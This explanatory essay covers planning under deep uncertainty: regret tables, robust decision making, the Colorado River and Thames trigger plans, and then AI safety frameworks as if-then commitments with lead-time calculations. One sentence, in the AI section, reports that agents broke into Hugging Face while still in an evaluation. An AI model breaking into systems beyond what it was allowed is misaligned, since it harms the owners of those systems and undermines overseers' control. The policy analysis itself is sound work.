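NOAA's atlas is public, free and authoritative, which is why so many regulations cite it. But it depends on federal money, and a single decision in 2025 stopped work on half of it. Insurers have a steady income and lose money when their estimates are wrong, but they have usually kept their claims data private for competitive advantage. Trout and colleagues expect that advantage to fade quickly in AI, because old claims will soon be of little use for judging new systems. They recommend a shared database and note that US law already lets insurers pool claims data.

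Insurers also offer a precedent. In response to rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s, American anesthesiologists and insurers began to analyze confidential claims together and use the findings to make practice safer. Deaths from anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Many observers credit the project with much of the fall, though there is no comparison group to measure its effect. The project also had decades to work, and patients' bodies reacted to anesthetics in much the same way throughout.

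Insurers are less reliable at keeping records of near misses. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some insurers have helped customers conceal damaging information to protect them from lawsuits, and conclude that governments will have to require disclosure of severe incidents. Model providers hold the usage data but have an obvious interest in what it shows.

Providers could report usage every month, insurers could pool claims with customers' names removed, and an independent body could publish the rates with the date and model version attached. A small levy on every AI insurance policy could pay for this work, so the next revision would not depend on another one-time appropriation.

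## Planning without agreed probabilities

A town can't rebuild its levee with each new forecast the way an insurer can revise its prices every month. The experts it consults may also disagree about the odds of a flood, which model to use to estimate them, or how bad each outcome would be. Planners call such disagreement deep uncertainty, and they have developed ways to choose a plan without resolving it first.

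### Robust decision making, step by step

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the next one hundred years*, described one of these methods, robust decision making, which they developed at the research institute RAND. Lempert and colleagues ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. The method has five steps:

1. Planners and the people affected list their options, the things they can't control and the results they care about.
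2. Analysts simulate each option in thousands of futures, which they choose to cover a wide range, not to match a forecast.
3. An algorithm searches the results for conditions that the failures have in common, such as a long drought combined with high demand.
4. Planners revise the plan. They can add measures that reduce the damage under those conditions, or measures that make the conditions less likely.
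5. They compare the costs and results of the revised plans, and return to the second step until they can accept the remaining trade-offs.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this with the usual practice of using models to describe a best-estimate future. The third step resembles reservoir stress tests, but its purpose is to redesign the plan.

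### Regret and the three levees

Analysts often compare plans by their regret, or shortfall from the best plan for each future, as Ray and colleagues did for the Nepalese dam. Suppose a town can build a low levee, a high one, or a low one with foundations strong enough for it to be raised later. The river may change slowly or fast. The costs, in millions of dollars, include construction and flood damage.

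| Plan | Cost if change is slow | Cost if change is fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low levee | 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| High levee | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Low levee built to be raised | 15 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The levee built to be raised later is never the cheapest, but it never costs more than $5 million above the cheapest. A town that considered only the worst possible cost would choose the high levee, which never costs more than $40 million, and would waste $30 million if the river changed slowly. Regret measures the cost of spending too much as well as too little.

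The table contains no probabilities, but anyone can calculate which probabilities would justify each choice. If p is the chance of fast change, the expected costs are

low levee: 10 + 90p

high levee: 40

levee built to be raised: 15 + 30p

The low levee is cheapest on average if p is below about 8%, and the high levee is cheapest if p is above about 83%. Between those values, the third option is cheapest. Two council members who put p at 20% and 70% can therefore vote for the same levee.

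### How the Colorado River was divided

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. A 1922 agreement gave the upper and lower basins 7.5 million acre-feet a year each (an acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot). A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million.

The Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2025) reports that the negotiators of the 1922 Colorado River Compact assumed an average flow of 16.4 million acre-feet a year. The river actually averaged 14.6 million from 1906 to 2023, and only 12.5 million from 2000 to 2023. Water allocations total 16.5 million, about a third more than the river has carried since 2000. The climate scientist Brad Udall explains in Smithsonian magazine's *A Century Ago, This Water Agreement Changed the West* that the negotiators relied on data from an unusually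 wet period. The short record at Suwanee Creek led to the opposite error because it came from dry years.

Later planners had much longer records but still tied their projections closely to them. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's largest dams, long used the index sequential method, which replays the historical record from different starting years. A three-year record, A, B and C, would give the futures ABC, BCA and CAB. These all have the same average, so none can be drier overall than the past. The Bureau has since changed its approach. *A new lens on the Colorado River* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) reports that the Bureau's new flow data differ significantly from the data behind its 2007 reservoir rules and a 2019 drought plan.

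### The 2012 Basin Study

In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau began the Colorado River Basin Study, which covered the river's next 50 years, and used robust decision making to structure it. They combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios of demand and two of reservoir operation, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records and reconstructions of earlier climates, others from climate models. The researchers simulated the river month by month to 2060 and checked whether the system met goals such as keeping Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

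The lower states were vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its average over an eight-year drought fell below 13 million. Both had already occurred in the historical record, so planners could take the danger seriously without trusting a climate model.

The researchers then tested four packages of measures, including saving water in cities and on farms, reusing wastewater and removing salt from seawater. In the simulations, a manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, each year, along with the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set values, the manager added the next measure on the package's list. In futures with declining flow, the two most protective packages cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package designed around environmental concerns cost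 about $5 billion but left Lake Mead critically low more often. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) lists conservation in cities, conservation on farms and groundwater desalination among the options that consistently helped.

Bloom extended the analysis in 2015 and compared plans with triggers against two fixed plans, one that continued current management and one that implemented every measure. Regret was high for current management in dry futures and for implementing everything in wet ones. The plans with triggers were more balanced, but they still led to too little investment in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

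Part of the reason is that planners learn slowly which future they are in. Bloom simulated a planner who in 2012 gave a 50% probability to declining flow, 25% to severely declining flow and 25% to neither. The simulated flow was declining severely. By 2040 the planner had ruled out "neither" but was still not certain that the decline was severe.

The follow-up analysis also reintroduced probabilities at the end. If the chance of severe decline is about 30%, the measures in the Basin Study are probably not enough, and the region needs larger changes, such as new water prices and markets. The states can use this result without agreeing on an exact probability, as long as they agree on whether it is likely to be as high as 30%.

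### The rules that replaced those expiring in 2026

The 2007 rules tied releases and deliveries to reservoir levels, so they were already a plan with triggers. The triggers worked as written, and the government has cut deliveries to Arizona, Nevada and Mexico since 2020. But the cuts were too small. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) concedes that the rules were "not robust enough", even with further measures in 2014, 2019 and 2024. By August 2026, Lakes Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, which is about one year's flow at the average since 2000 and the least they had held since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

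The Bureau of Reclamation used methods for deep uncertainty to compare possible new rules. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why the Bureau does not trust a single risk percentage. Such a figure is the share of simulated futures in which something goes wrong, for example Lake Powell falling too low for its dam to generate power, and it can change greatly depending on which futures are simulated. Planners overlook real dangers if the set is too mild and impose unnecessary cuts if it is too harsh.

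The Bureau ran each option through 1,200 futures, which combined 400 flow sequences with three starting reservoir levels. It defined robustness as the share of futures in which an option met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month until 2060. It used these scores to rank the options, not to predict the chance of success. An algorithm then searched for the measure of drought that best separated the failures from the successes.

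One option set each year's release from Lake Powell at 65% of the river's average flow over the previous three years. It was likely to miss the 3,500-foot goal if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. The worst decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so the option would probably fail unless the future was wetter than the recent past.

Newer data make that even less likely. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts the average for the past seven years at 10.3 million acre-feet. For the decade that began with those years to average 11.9 million, the next three years would have to average 15.6 million, well above the long-term average of 14.6 million.

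The analysis did not bring the seven states' governors to an agreement, and in August 2026 the Department of the Interior adopted a ten-year framework. It allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year in the lower states but leaves the rules to be rewritten about every two years to reflect the river's condition and any later agreement.

The Colorado River rules for 2027 and 2028 cut deliveries to the lower states by 1.25 million acre-feet a year (Bureau of Reclamation, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). Under the states' proposed division, Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet (27% of its normal share), California 440,000 (10%) and Nevada 50,000 (17%). The states would also voluntarily save at least 700,000 acre-feet over the two years, bringing the total to about 1.6 million a year. Bloom's example of a robust plan for a river with below-average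 flow and severe drought called for 2.1 million a year by 2030, in new supply or lower demand.

The new rules also use triggers. According to a Bureau of Reclamation factsheet, they divide Lake Powell's level into three ranges, with yearly releases between 6 million and 8.23 million acre-feet. The lake was in the lowest range when the water year began on October 1.

Nevada has sued over the federal plan for the Colorado River, and Arizona moved to join the suit in October because the plan could sharply reduce its share of the water (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada's Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*).

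Analysts used robust decision making to identify the river's weak points 14 years before the old rules expired, but the method could not determine who should give up water. A regret table treats the region as one decision-maker, and a plan with low regret for the region can still have high regret for Arizona.

### Triggers on the Thames and in the Netherlands

England's Environment Agency designed its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, to change as the sea rises. The plan covers more than a million people in and around London, where the Thames Barrier has held back dangerous tides since the 1980s. Planners expected about 90 cm of sea-level rise this century but also considered an extreme case of 2.7 meters. They worked out a sequence of measures, from repairing and raising river walls to building a new barrier, and estimated how much sea-level rise each could handle, rather than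 building for either figure. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the Barrier closes. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency brings the later decisions forward.

The first full review, published in 2023, moved the agency's deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls let the Barrier stay open on more tides, which leaves time for maintenance. The agency also plans to choose a long-term solution by 2040 and have it working by 2070. This is encouraging but limited evidence that triggers work. The plan changed while there was still time to act, but it changed through a scheduled review, and nobody has yet had to pay for the most expensive step.

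A trigger also needs an indicator that does not swing widely from year to year. In the winter of 2013–14 the Barrier closed 50 times, far more than usual, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. It closed only a few times in each of the following winters. A rule that reacted to one winter's closures would have sped up work before sea-level rise made it necessary.

Dutch planners use a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which lays out their options like a subway map. Each measure is a line that ends at the sea level or river flow where the measure stops being sufficient, and planners must switch to another line before then. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* lists the method alongside robust decision making and notes that people have applied such methods mostly to water. The Dutch government's Delta Programme uses the idea and reviews its strategies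 every six years. The first review, in 2020, largely kept the existing course to 2050 but recognized that faster sea-level rise could require larger changes afterwards.

The choice of indicator determines how early planners can see a change. Suppose a river's typical flood grows by one standard deviation of its yearly peaks over a century. By the earlier formula for the standard error of a slope, the trend would take about 78 years to reach two standard errors. If the average sea level rises by 4 mm a year and varies by 3 cm from year to year, that trend would reach two standard errors in about 14 years. Sea level is therefore a much better trigger than flood peaks, even if people fear floods more.

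### Objections and replies

Critics of these methods object that the results depend on which futures the analysts include. Suppose plan A meets its goal in 90% of wet futures and 20% of dry ones, while plan B meets it in 60% and 50%. If half the futures are dry, both plans score 55%. Plan A scores higher if a third are dry (67% to 57%), and plan B scores higher if two-thirds are dry (53% to 43%). A robustness score therefore weights the futures, even though nobody calls the weights probabilities.

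Regret has the same weakness. Suppose the levee example also includes a third future, in which the river rises before the town can raise its levee. In that future, the low levee costs $300 million, the high one $60 million and the one built to be raised $120 million. Their worst regrets become $240 million, $30 million and $60 million, respectively, so the high levee is now the best choice.

The Bureau of Reclamation's reply is to choose the futures systematically. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* describes the need for such a set, and the Bureau designed its own to leave few gaps between the conditions it tested. It also built a public website where people can test their own rules for the river, and users had created 356 strategies by November 2025. These steps reduce the problem but do not remove it. The better reply is that planners should rely less on the scores and more on the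 conditions under which a plan fails. In the example of plans A and B, A usually fails in dry futures, however many of them the analysts include.

Another objection is that caution costs money. The more protective packages in the Basin Study cost billions of dollars a year, and buying them all would lead to regret if the rain returned. Regret calculations include the cost of unneeded protection, as the high levee shows, and triggers postpone part of the spending. But flexibility also costs money. Strong foundations cost $5 million in the levee example, and if they cost $35 million, the high levee would be the better choice.

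The most serious objection is that refusing to state probabilities can hide a judgment about them. A town that builds the high levee to be safe is acting as if the chance of fast change were above 83%, unless it is willing to pay extra to avoid the worst case. The remedy is to publish the break-even probabilities. If these are far apart, like the levee's 8% and 83%, people with very different beliefs can still agree on a decision. If the decision changes at 30%, as with severe decline on the Colorado, those people need to argue about the evidence.

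Planners should also use good evidence about the odds when they have it. The growth of AI time horizons is far larger than its standard error, so planners would discard useful information if half of their futures showed no growth.

### AI safety frameworks as plans with triggers

AI policy has borrowed more from trigger plans than from simulations of thousands of futures. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) proposed that developers commit in advance to particular safeguards if their models gain particular abilities. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that ordinary users could not easily get that help from it. People who disagree about whether or when such a model will arrive can still agree on the commitment.

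Several large AI companies have safety frameworks of this kind. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that the policy required for models able to give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had this ability, but could no longer rule it out. This was a good way to handle an uncertain measurement, and it worked because the safeguards were ready.

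A commitment to stop has proved harder to keep. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the promise because it doubted that stopping alone would help while its competitors continued. The states that share the Colorado River have a similar problem, since each would prefer the others to cut their water use first. A trigger is more credible if it binds everyone who could gain by ignoring it, which for AI would require a law or an agreement among companies.

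Triggers also need measurements that outsiders can check. Anyone can look up the level of Lake Powell, so the states can dispute the cuts but not whether the lake has reached a trigger. Outsiders can't check in the same way whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for faster AI research, because the company redacted much of METR's evidence.

The measurement must also come early enough. If a company tests a model only shortly before release, its safeguards can't prevent harm during development. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in an evaluation.

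### Whether the response can arrive in time

A trigger is useful only if the response is ready before the danger. The time between them, called the lead time, includes noticing the change, deciding what to do and doing it. If the measured quantity doubles every D months and the response takes L months, the trigger must be no higher than

danger level / 2^(L/D)

Suppose a safeguard must be ready when AI models can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks. The table uses an assumed doubling time of four months for the length of tasks that models can complete, close to METR's recent estimate.

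| Lead time | Growth during the lead time | Latest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | × 1.2 | 135 hours |
| 3 months | × 1.7 | 95 hours |
| 6 months | × 2.8 | 57 hours |
| 12 months | × 8 | 20 hours |
| 18 months | × 23 | 7 hours |

The last row matches a current proposal, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The news outlet Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At a four-month doubling time, capabilities would grow by a factor of about 23 in that time. Across the 95% interval for the doubling time, the factor is between 12 and 29, and even at the slower pace of earlier years it is about 6.

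The longest horizon METR had measured passed 7 hours around the beginning of 2026. If 160 hours were the danger level, an 18-month process would have needed to start then. A law signed in January 2027 would take effect in about July 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers.

The same delay matters much less in flood planning. If the odds of a flood grow by 2% a year, they rise by only 3% in 18 months. London's planners have allowed 30 years between choosing a long-term solution and needing it, and at 5 mm a year the sea would rise 15 cm in that time.

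The factor of 23 measures capability, not harm, and harm may grow more slowly. Capability growth may also slow, and companies may start to comply before a law takes effect. A trigger set far below the danger level would then lead governments to prepare for a danger that arrives late or not at all.

Early preparation is therefore most attractive when it is cheap, like building a levee's foundations so that the levee can be raised later. Congress could hire evaluators, write the tests and secure access to companies' models now, and delay the expensive limits until a measurement reaches the trigger. If that preparation cut the lead time from 18 months to three, the trigger in the table could rise from 7 hours to 95, and the government would have far more evidence before it imposed the limits.

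Uncertain measurements require a further margin. METR's intervals for recent models are so wide that a regulator who waited for the lower end to pass a trigger could act more than a year late. Acting on the upper end would be safer but would cause more false alarms. These are easier to accept if the trigger starts preparation instead of stopping a company's work.
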